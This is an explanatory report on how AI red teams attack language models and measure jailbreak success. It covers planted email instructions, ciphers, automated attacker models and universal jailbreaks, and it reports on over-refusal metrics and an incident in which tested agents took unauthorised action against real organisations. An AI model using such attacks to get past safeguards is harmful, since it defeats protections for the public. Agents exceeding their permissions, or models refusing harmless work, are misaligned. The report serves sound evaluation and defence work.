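A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 0. One that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones scores 0.45, while one that refuses 85% and 6% scores 0.79.

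Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. Nine of the 18 models tended to hedge on dual-use requests but still help, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

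## How red teams search for failures

Developers can't prove that a model's safeguards will hold, so they look for failures by attacking it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military, which was using it by the 1960s for exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. The term later spread to computer security. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and attack predictive models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how that team works now.

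### One exercise from start to finish

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with a harm and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts with a favourite attack is less likely to find a failure that matters.

Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant that reads its employees' email and can reply to it.

1. The team chooses a harm, which is that a confidential contract reaches a competitor.
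2. It chooses an attacker to imitate, in this case someone at the competitor who knows an employee's address but has no account at the company.
3. It fixes the access and the budget. The testers have two weeks, and they may only send emails to a test mailbox and read the replies. The mailbox contains invented contracts, so a successful attack leaks nothing real.
4. The testers send emails with planted instructions, beginning with simple ones and adapting them to the replies.
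5. The test software records every email and everything the assistant does. The testers repeat any attack that works, because a model can respond differently to the same input.
6. A judge decides which attempts succeeded. The team agreed beforehand that text from a contract must reach the attacker, so an empty promise to send one doesn't count.
7. The team reports each successful attack to the developers, with the steps that reproduce it and the weakness behind it.
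8. The developers make the assistant ask its user before it sends a document to a new address. The testers repeat the old attacks, then look for ways around the new check.

By repeating old attacks, testers learn only whether developers have fixed those weaknesses, and the fixes can introduce new risks. Microsoft therefore put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair.

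No number of rounds of red teaming makes a model unbreakable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Their practical aim, taken from computer security, is to make an attack cost the attacker more than it is worth.

### What a clean result means

If the testers in this example never obtain a contract, the company has learned that one team imitating an outsider did not succeed in two weeks, but very little about what a dishonest employee could do by typing requests to the assistant directly, or what an outsider could do by running an automated attack for months.

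The testers' level of access affects what their results show. If testers know the system's full design and still fail to break it, an outsider who knows less will probably fail too. If they succeed, the attack may depend on knowledge that no outsider has. When testers have less access than a real attacker, a successful attack is alarming, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the system is safe. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats the level of access as a main design decision, along with who is on the team and what guidance they receive.

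*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for imitating attackers realistically. On a hosted service, the attacker should have a limited number of queries, because the provider can ban accounts and fix weaknesses. With a downloaded model, testers should assume that the attacker can fine-tune it. If a few steps of training remove the model's refusals, it has not passed a realistic test, even if it resists every computed suffix.

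Microsoft's red team imitates ordinary users who run into harmful content by accident, as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think accidental exposure is probably worse than the same content reaching someone who worked to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five of them:

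| System | Person imitated | What the testers did | Problem under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads text and pictures | Malicious user | Put harmful instructions in a picture | The model often complied, though it usually refused the same kind of request as text |
| Advanced language model | Scammer | Jailbroke the model and connected it to speech software | The result was an automated system for talking people into scams |
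| Chatbot | User in distress | Held conversations about bereavement, depression and self-harm | Poor answers could damage the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Ordinary user | Requested scenes 50 times each without stating anyone's gender | The pictures could reinforce stereotypes about bosses and secretaries |
| Video-processing application | Malicious user | Uploaded a specially made video file | An outdated component could expose the company's internal resources |

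A team that tested only the language model would have missed the flaw in the video application, which was in a separate component. The fix was to update that component and isolate it from the network.

Simple attacks often worked as well as or better than computed ones. People on forums share handwritten jailbreaks much more widely than computed suffixes. The testers also combined methods. In one operation, they used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions, then planted instructions that made the system write a script using those functions. Running the script gave them private user data.

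The team chooses attacks to suit the model. Testing a small model with encoded requests wastes effort if the model can't read the encoding. Larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak.

Harmful content is harder to assess than an ordinary software flaw, which testers can usually reproduce and explain. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, they may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would work. They also need a detailed policy to decide whether the answer is harmful. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT helps testers cover more prompts by generating variations, running attacks and scoring the answers. A language model can judge simple matters such as hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team brings in specialists.

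Language and culture cause similar difficulties. Microsoft did the safety training for its Phi-3.5 models only in English, but in tests the refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It is not yet known whether they also carry over to languages with much less training data. People in different places may also disagree about what counts as harmful.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, in which testers run many models on the same fixed questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they cover only harms that someone has already defined. Red teams can discover new harms, which may later become benchmark questions. Their paper gives no overall count of failures, so it is better evidence about how to test products than about how safe Microsoft's products are.

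### What different teams find and miss

Feffer and colleagues examined six published red-teaming exercises, which tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and a group of models at the DEF CON hacking conference. The makeup of each team strongly influenced which risks it explored.

Experts explored risks in more detail than crowds did. They usually had fewer limits on time and computing, and some received versions of the model without safeguards. Unlike most testers, a chemist can tell whether an answer about chemistry would work. But the risks tested depend on which experts are invited, and a team of chemists and biologists may never test for fraud.

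Crowds of testers bring more ideas, but each tester usually has limited time. In one exercise, people kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model failed easily there. Harms that are harder to elicit may go untested, and adding more people with the same time limit and incentives won't necessarily help.

A competition can direct effort towards a hard target by paying only for success there. Anthropic's prize for jailbreaking its prototype classifiers worked this way, although many participants exploited the scoring instead. If a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, receives no reports for a month, the system may be strong, the payment may be too low, or skilled people may have rejected the terms. After OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, one user of the Hacker News forum wrote that the subject suited them but "signing an NDA [non-disclosure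 agreement] in this area is a lot to ask". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the comment as a possible sign that capable people are staying away.

Government institutes can get access that ordinary outsiders can't, including to models before release. They depend on developers' cooperation for this.

### The UK institute and GPT-5.6 Sol

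AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its 2026 launch. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, relays the results from OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing, and developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. They also did not seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks, unlike the disguises that sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions.

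OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported. Any fixes it made between rounds did not stop AISI from finding another universal jailbreak in the next round.

AISI does not seem to have published its own account of these tests. Its blog covers many of its evaluations from 2026, but not this one. The public evidence therefore comes from the developer, by way of a vendor, and does not include how many people took part, how long they worked in total or what they knew about the safeguards. "Within hours" could describe one expert with ordinary access or a large team with inside knowledge, and the chance that a criminal could do the same would be very different in each case.

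In the system card, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours of computing on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years on a single A100, a processor widely used for AI. The company also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at several points. A jailbreak that lasts through a long task weakens this argument because it may get the attacker past several steps at once. Account checks and monitoring might still catch the attacker.

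AISI's earlier test of GPT-5.5 shows why retesting matters. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests. The institute could not verify OpenAI's final fix, so outsiders had to rely on the company's claim that it worked.

Evaluators also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards removed to find out what the model could do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of Sol and the two newer models in a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled, and warns that the results don't reflect public use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, received both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one. Harmful output in such a test isn't a jailbreak, because there was no safeguard to get past. The test shows how much a successful jailbreak might make available, but measuring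 how hard one is to find requires testing the safeguards themselves.

Tests without safeguards can also endanger people outside the laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber evaluation in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. On 28 July, the security team noticed unusual data transfers out of AISI's research systems. Agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A test plan therefore has to limit what both the model and the testers can reach.

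### Automated attackers

Human testing takes time and depends on the testers' imagination. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) gives this as a reason to automate testing, and uses DeepMind's language model Gopher as its example. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another, and a classifier to pick out offensive answers. Feffer and colleagues point out that developers train such classifiers on existing datasets, which contain only certain kinds of offensive text. The search can therefore miss any kind that the classifier doesn't recognise.

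Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, describe a common modern version with three models:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt x.
2. The target model gives an answer y.
3. A judge model gives the pair a score S(x, y), from 0 for a refusal to 100 for an answer that meets every criterion.
4. Training adjusts the attacker so that it becomes more likely to write prompts like those with high scores.

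Red teams repeat these steps to search for the attacker with the highest average score. Reinforcement learning for chatbots works in much the same way, except that here the reward is for harmful answers.

The search can fail when too few prompts succeed for the attacker to learn from. Suppose one in 10,000 of the attacker's early prompts succeeds, and each training step uses 64 prompts. About one step in 160 will include a success. In the others, every prompt scores zero, so training can't favor the ones that came closest to succeeding. To address this, Burzyński and colleagues first trained the attacker against a version of the target with weakened refusals, then gradually restored the original.

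They compared this gradual method with training directly against the original, using gpt-oss-120b and four tasks on which thousands of earlier attempts had failed. The gradual method succeeded on all four, with average success rates of 26% to 61%, while the direct method found nothing on three of them. A developer who used only the direct method would have missed serious weaknesses on those three tasks.

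Training one attacker on eight tasks together and testing it on 39 new ones changed the ranking. The direct method then succeeded 56% of the time and the gradual method 54%. Easier tasks in the mixture may have given the direct attacker something to learn from. If an automated attacker finds no failures, that result is hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker was trained.

Judge errors are another weakness, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. If a judge gives high scores to confident nonsense, the attacker will learn to elicit it. Burzyński and colleagues reduced this risk with strict rules that gave no credit for merely failing to refuse. But their judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also a target, and in tests on that model the judge and the target may have shared the same gaps in knowledge.

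An automated attacker may also keep repeating one successful trick, as crowdsourced testers do, because it is rewarded no more for finding a new one. In earlier research, OpenAI addressed this by having one model brainstorm different goals and training another to find attacks that were both varied and successful.

GPT-Red, the model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, is the company's largest effort of this kind. OpenAI says the training used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as success. Human testers make the same choices when they plan an exercise.

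An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack, so an automated attacker can do more than vary known attacks. When GPT-Red later attacked the office vending machine, it started with a description of the system and a close simulation in which it could watch the agent's actions. A real outsider might have neither. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than human testers, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they had the same amount of time or number of attempts. The results are for prompt injection and don't show that GPT-Red would be equally good at finding jailbreaks for weapons advice. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers, and it keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't exploit it.

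### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can be useful inside a company, but they object that companies and governments also offer it as an answer to every concern about AI safety. The researchers say this verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

There is no agreement on what red-teaming covers. Executive Order 14110 defined the term but didn't specify which flaws to look for, who should take part, what resources they should have or what should happen to the findings. Six red-teaming exercises differed on all these points. Some teams investigated a specific danger to national security, while others were told to find anything "harmful". Only three of the six published examples of the failures they found, and one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. So when a company announces that it has red-teamed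 a model, the public learns almost nothing about how safe the model is.

Feffer and colleagues propose questions to answer before, during and after each exercise to make exercises easier to compare. These include which version of the model the team tested, what level of risk would be acceptable, whether the testers' resources matched a real attacker's and who is responsible for repairs.

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and testing company, address some of the same vagueness in their roadmap, though they do not discuss the "theater" charge. They want testers to begin with a realistic threat and the product's safety rules instead of an abstract idea of harm. A writing assistant for novelists may need to describe a murder, but a mathematics tutor for children does not. Testers who know the product can decide in advance what would count as a failure.

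They also test the system around the model, because access to a payment tool can make a harmless model dangerous, and monitoring can make a weak model safer by getting an attacker banned. They recommend testing each safeguard separately, since a strong one may hide a weak one. They also want more tests of long conversations, because models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks over several messages.

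These proposals would make a test more meaningful, but they wouldn't resolve the complaint about secrecy. A company could test a whole product against a realistic attacker and publish only that it passed. A fixed list of product rules could also discourage the open-ended search for new harms that Microsoft's team values. AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found serious failures and led to repairs, so they were not theatre in Feffer and colleagues' sense, but outsiders can't check the most important details.

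### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who discovers a jailbreak independently may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

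Looking for jailbreaks can violate a developer's usage policy, since these policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful output. Companies often promise not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith, but it is unclear whether these promises cover jailbreaks.

Existing programmes vary in what they let participants publish. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic accept selected participants who sign an NDA. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing even a fixed jailbreak without the company's consent. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. By contrast, anyone can join Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 without signing an NDA. Participants can warn other companies and publish their findings after agreeing on the timing, but they aren't paid.

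Professional evaluators face restrictions too. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post about the evaluation. METR discloses this at the top of the post.

Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can fix it would help criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for warning governments and other affected companies. Developers now mostly judge severity by private rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the criteria to be published.

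For the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, assess them and notify every affected developer at once. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

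Jailbreaks don't fit perfectly into a reporting programme. Google argues that such a programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol offer some support to both sides, since OpenAI could mitigate each reported attack before launch, but testers found more in every round.

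Flaws in open-weight models are even harder to disclose safely. A software company can ask researchers to delay publishing a flaw until its customers have installed a fix, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

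## How red-team results are measured

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Suppose testers send a model each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 5%. If the testers instead count a request as a success when any of its ten attempts works, the same results could give anything from 5% (five requests worked every time) to 50% (fifty requests worked once each). Researchers publish both figures as attack success rates.

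### What moves the rate

The choice of requests can decide whether a model appears to fail at all. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit FAR.AI compiled two sets of 180 harmful requests each about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The requests in one set ask for specific technical details without stating a purpose, while those in the other are less technical and plainly harmful. The researchers sent each request to four models ten times with no jailbreak technique, and counted a model as helping if any of its ten answers gave real help. With the same judge for both sets, Grok 4.5 helped with 15 of the 180 technical requests (8.3%) and none of the plainly harmful ones.

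The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% over ten attempts, 63% over 100, and 99.3% over 500. The chance of success per attempt can also be calculated from the overall success rate. Grok 4.5 helped with 7 of the 36 technical requests on radiological and nuclear threats, or 19%. If all 36 were equally likely to work, each attempt would need only a 2% chance of success to produce that figure over ten attempts at each request.

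In practice, successes cluster on certain requests, as they did in Gray Swan's results for prompt injection. If half of the requests work 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but only about 43% of the requests will have worked at least once after 100 attempts at each. Testers can avoid the problem by measuring the success rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating one rate from another.

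The judge's threshold also affects the attack success rate. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini score every answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and what share of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. An answer that met the first two thresholds but contained 45% of the details therefore failed, but would have succeeded if the third threshold had been 0.4. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chouldechova and colleagues argued in 2025 that comparisons between attack success rates are often invalid because researchers measure them differently.

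### When a willing answer is useless

The simplest judge checks whether the model refused and counts every other response as harmful. Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot that must never discuss the weather and asks for tomorrow's forecast. If the chatbot agrees but only explains what a forecast is, or invents one, this judge counts the response as harmful even though the user didn't get a real forecast.

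StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to deal with this. Its judge also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The benchmark's developers found that many published jailbreaks produced answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to harmless prompts, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

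A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to respond to a harmful request dishonestly, with text that looked harmful but contained deliberate mistakes. A judge that checked facts should reject most of them. The researchers compared several existing methods with their own, SEAV, which works in four stages:

1. It splits the answer into steps.
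2. It searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant to the request.
3. It works out which steps depend on others, and checks that they come in a possible order.
4. It scores how usable the whole answer is, from 0 to 1, and counts anything above 0.25 as a success.

The test of the third stage used 137 ordinary how-to guides with their steps rearranged, either into another order that would still work or into one that would not. The table gives the results for four of the methods, all using Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model. For each method, the last two columns cover only the guides it had accepted in their original order.

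| Method | Deliberately wrong answers accepted | Guides rejected after an impossible reordering | Guides rejected after a valid reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model as judge | 57.8% | 71.9% | 26.6% |
| The same judge with web search | 57.1% | 81.7% | 13.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 61.0% | 9.6% |

StrongREJECT scores how convincing an answer is, so it unsurprisingly accepted almost all of the 154 convincing answers that were presumed wrong. SEAV accepted 42.2% of them. Nobody separately confirmed that all 154 were wrong, so some of these acceptances may be correct. On 262 answers that people had already labelled, StrongREJECT agreed with the labels 92.0% of the time and SEAV 91.6%, so SEAV's advantage is in catching answers that are convincing but wrong.

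SEAV's advantage is less clear for reordered steps. The judge with web search caught more of the impossible orders than SEAV did, but it had accepted only 60 of the 137 original guides, compared with SEAV's 136.

The choice of judging model can matter more than the choice of method. When Wu and colleagues ran SEAV with a different model, GLM-5, the share of deliberately wrong answers it accepted fell by 24 percentage points, to 18.2%. By comparison, SEAV's lead over the next-best method was 15 points.

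Wu and colleagues also applied SEAV to multi-step answers that older benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 answers from one benchmark, 17 of 49 from another, 15 of 68 from a third and none of 77 from a fourth. They treat these rejections as disagreements with the labels, not proof that the labels are wrong. SEAV can also be too lenient, accepting steps as vague as "drill a hole". At about $200 per 1,000 answers, it is too expensive to use on every attempt in a large automated search.

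Answering some requests, such as how to make a chemical weapon, is a serious failure even if the answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can understate the risk in such cases. A team can report separately how often the safeguards failed and how often the attacker got something usable.

### Whether a jailbroken model is still competent

A jailbreak may also make the model worse at the task, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Measuring it on harmful requests would require experts to verify dangerous answers, so researchers instead apply the jailbreak to harmless questions with known answers and see how far accuracy falls.

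In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues used questions on mathematics and biology to measure how much performance Claude 3.5 Haiku and models from the Llama 3.1 family lost under eight attacks. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, the loss ranged from almost nothing for fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaks to more than 90% for attacks in which another model rewrites the request. The large losses gave defenders some comfort, because an attacker who got past the safeguards with a rewritten request would be left with a much weaker model.

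Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on more capable models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, mostly from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, to five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers or other encodings. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

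Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 20.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.1. The paper also gives losses of 33.1% and 7.7%, apparently as shares of each model's normal score. (A fall from 60% to 40% correct is 20 points, but a third of the original score.)

Much of the difference came from decoding. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that decodes a question incorrectly will get the answer wrong however good it is at biology. So greater capability, which made GPT-4 easier to jailbreak with encoded requests, also reduces the tax.

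The loss was greater on questions that need more reasoning. The average loss across the models was 21.8% of the normal score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on the biology questions from WMDP, which mostly test recall. In a preliminary test of an agent carrying out a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

However, the loss of ability from the jailbreak an attacker would choose matters more than the average over all 28. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, most of the jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current classifier. Some complex ciphers got past it 52–92% of the time, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking combined high evasion with a low loss on all three models tested, getting past the classifier 92–100% of the time. It uses an automated search to find a string of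 text that makes a classifier miss a harmful request. The string leaves the question unchanged, which probably explains why Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 2% of its score. An exchange in which the model refused would also get past the classifier, so the evasion figures are not attack success rates.

OpenAI measured both how well a jailbreak evaded its safeguards and how well the model performed under it. Its testers applied the best universal jailbreak from their automated search to CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against that attack.

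This result and the 40% loss in Anthropic's preliminary test both come from long tasks, so task length doesn't determine the jailbreak tax. The two tests used different jailbreaks, and OpenAI had selected the best one from a very large search. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on a jailbreak tax to argue that a model is safe to release unless they have measured it for that model, jailbreak and kind of task. Their evidence covers only Claude models and harmless questions, and they assume that the results carry over to harmful ones.

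### FAR.AI's leaderboard

When a developer tests its own model with its own requests and judge, the result can't be compared with another company's. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that compares how several companies' models respond to the same attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include fictional settings, false claims of authority, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, and can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

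The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand, from the same 67 techniques. Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so they used three rounds for each model and domain:

1. They tried a combination on eight requests and kept it if at least four worked.
2. They tried it on 24 different requests and kept it if at least half worked.
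3. They ran it on all 72 requests in the domain and called it a universal jailbreak if at least 75% worked.

The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
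| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Attacks using expert-guided choices of technique were 12 times as likely to work on Grok 4.5 as attacks using random choices, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both kinds of attack succeeded in much the same domains, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

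The $58 and $278 figures are the total spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so finding all 63 on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a single universal jailbreak in a chosen domain. Outside biology, the estimate was $102–$206 on Grok 4.5 and $307–$581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round would pay up to $954 on Grok and $6,200 on Gemini. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for estimating an attacker's full cost.

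FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the paper reports no universal biology jailbreak for that model.

The judge may have contributed to that gap in biology. People on FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers to check it, and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If t is the true success rate, the judge will on average report:

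0.764 × t + 0.023 × (1 − t)

Because of the judge's errors, a true success rate of 1% is measured as 3%, and a true rate of 50% as 39%. A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests scores about 69%, which is too low to count as universal. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%.

These are averages, and the judge must miss fewer successes with some jailbreaks than with others, because the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The companies' filters are also a plausible reason for the lack of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because even without a jailbreak, they blocked more than 80% of biology requests before the model could answer. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some jailbreaks but don't expect this to change the ranking,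 which seems right given how far apart the models are.

The leaderboard has two other gaps. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were accurate, though they cite Zhu and colleagues' results as a reason not to expect a large loss of ability. Unlike FORTRESS, the leaderboard also includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would share first place. This matters for Claude Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology queries blocked and whose filters blocked all 360 requests when the researchers sent them without a jailbreak.

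### The MLCommons resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry association that publishes AI benchmarks, compares a model with itself. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the resilience gap as:

share of safe answers normally − share of safe answers under attack

One measure is the gap between how often a model answers harmful requests safely under normal conditions and how often it does so under attack, with the same judge scoring both sets of answers. Suppose one model's rate of safe answers falls from 98% to 78% under attack, while another's falls from 70% to 65%. The first model has a gap of 20 points and the second a gap of 5, but the second gives more harmful answers under attack. The gap measures only how much the attacks add, so reports should also give the starting rate.

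The resilience gap and FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks can also rank models differently. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on a model that normally answers every request safely, and calculate the gap from all the answers together. If one attack works on every request and the other 99 never work, the gap is only 1 point, but an attacker who knows the one that works can get an unsafe answer to any request. If every attack works on half of the requests, the gap is 50 points, but no attack reaches FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

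Using the same judge for two tests cancels some of its errors when the results are compared. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in both tests, the difference between the results hardly changes. Errors that depend on the attack don't cancel, such as when the judge can't read an answer written in a cipher. MLCommons now recommends checking the judge separately on each family of attacks, because an overall accuracy figure can hide these errors.

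The two projects' judges also tend to make different mistakes. The developers of the MLCommons safety judge set its thresholds to avoid passing harmful answers as safe, whereas FAR.AI's judge rarely raises a false alarm but misses almost a quarter of successful attacks. The two judges could therefore give different attack success rates for the same answers.

The MLCommons benchmark is much less useful for choosing a model today. Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models and did not name them, because version 0.5 was a draft to test the method. They planned a full version for early 2026. In February, MLCommons published a classification of jailbreaks and a method for building tests from it, but said this was "not a Benchmark release".

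### What zero successes can show

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random attacks. If a share r of all such attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − r)^1000, which is about 5% when r = 0.3%. The test therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way are universal by FAR.AI's judge and threshold. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

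The $14,200 figure comes from the same rule. It is a lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. The same figure applies to biology on Grok 4.5, where the search also found nothing, but having the same lower limit doesn't mean the models are equally strong.

A limit of 0.3% would still allow 300,000 working attacks among 100 million possible combinations. Even if only one combination in 100,000 worked, there would be about 1,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would miss all of them 99% of the time.

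Attackers don't have to choose at random either. The 500 expert-guided attacks also failed on these two models, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the success rate of attacks chosen this way. But one person chose all 500, spreading them evenly over the main techniques without adapting them to a particular model. Another expert might choose different attacks, and a real attacker would concentrate on whatever seemed to work.

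Timm and colleagues also excluded from the test any method that repeatedly queries the target and adjusts the attack to its responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They did so because of the cost, but noted that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The exclusion can matter a lot, since most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had originally been tested against fixed attacks and had stopped nearly all of them.

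For example, AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards before launch, with help that FAR.AI's testers lacked. According to OpenAI, AISI could see the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. FAR.AI tested the released version, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported. The two results are therefore compatible. Common techniques in fixed combinations rarely or never work on the released model, but skilled people with inside information could break earlier versions, and AISI expects more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

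Once simple attacks stop working, the effort needed to find a working attack is more informative than a success rate of zero. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but it reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

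## From a working jailbreak to an estimate of risk

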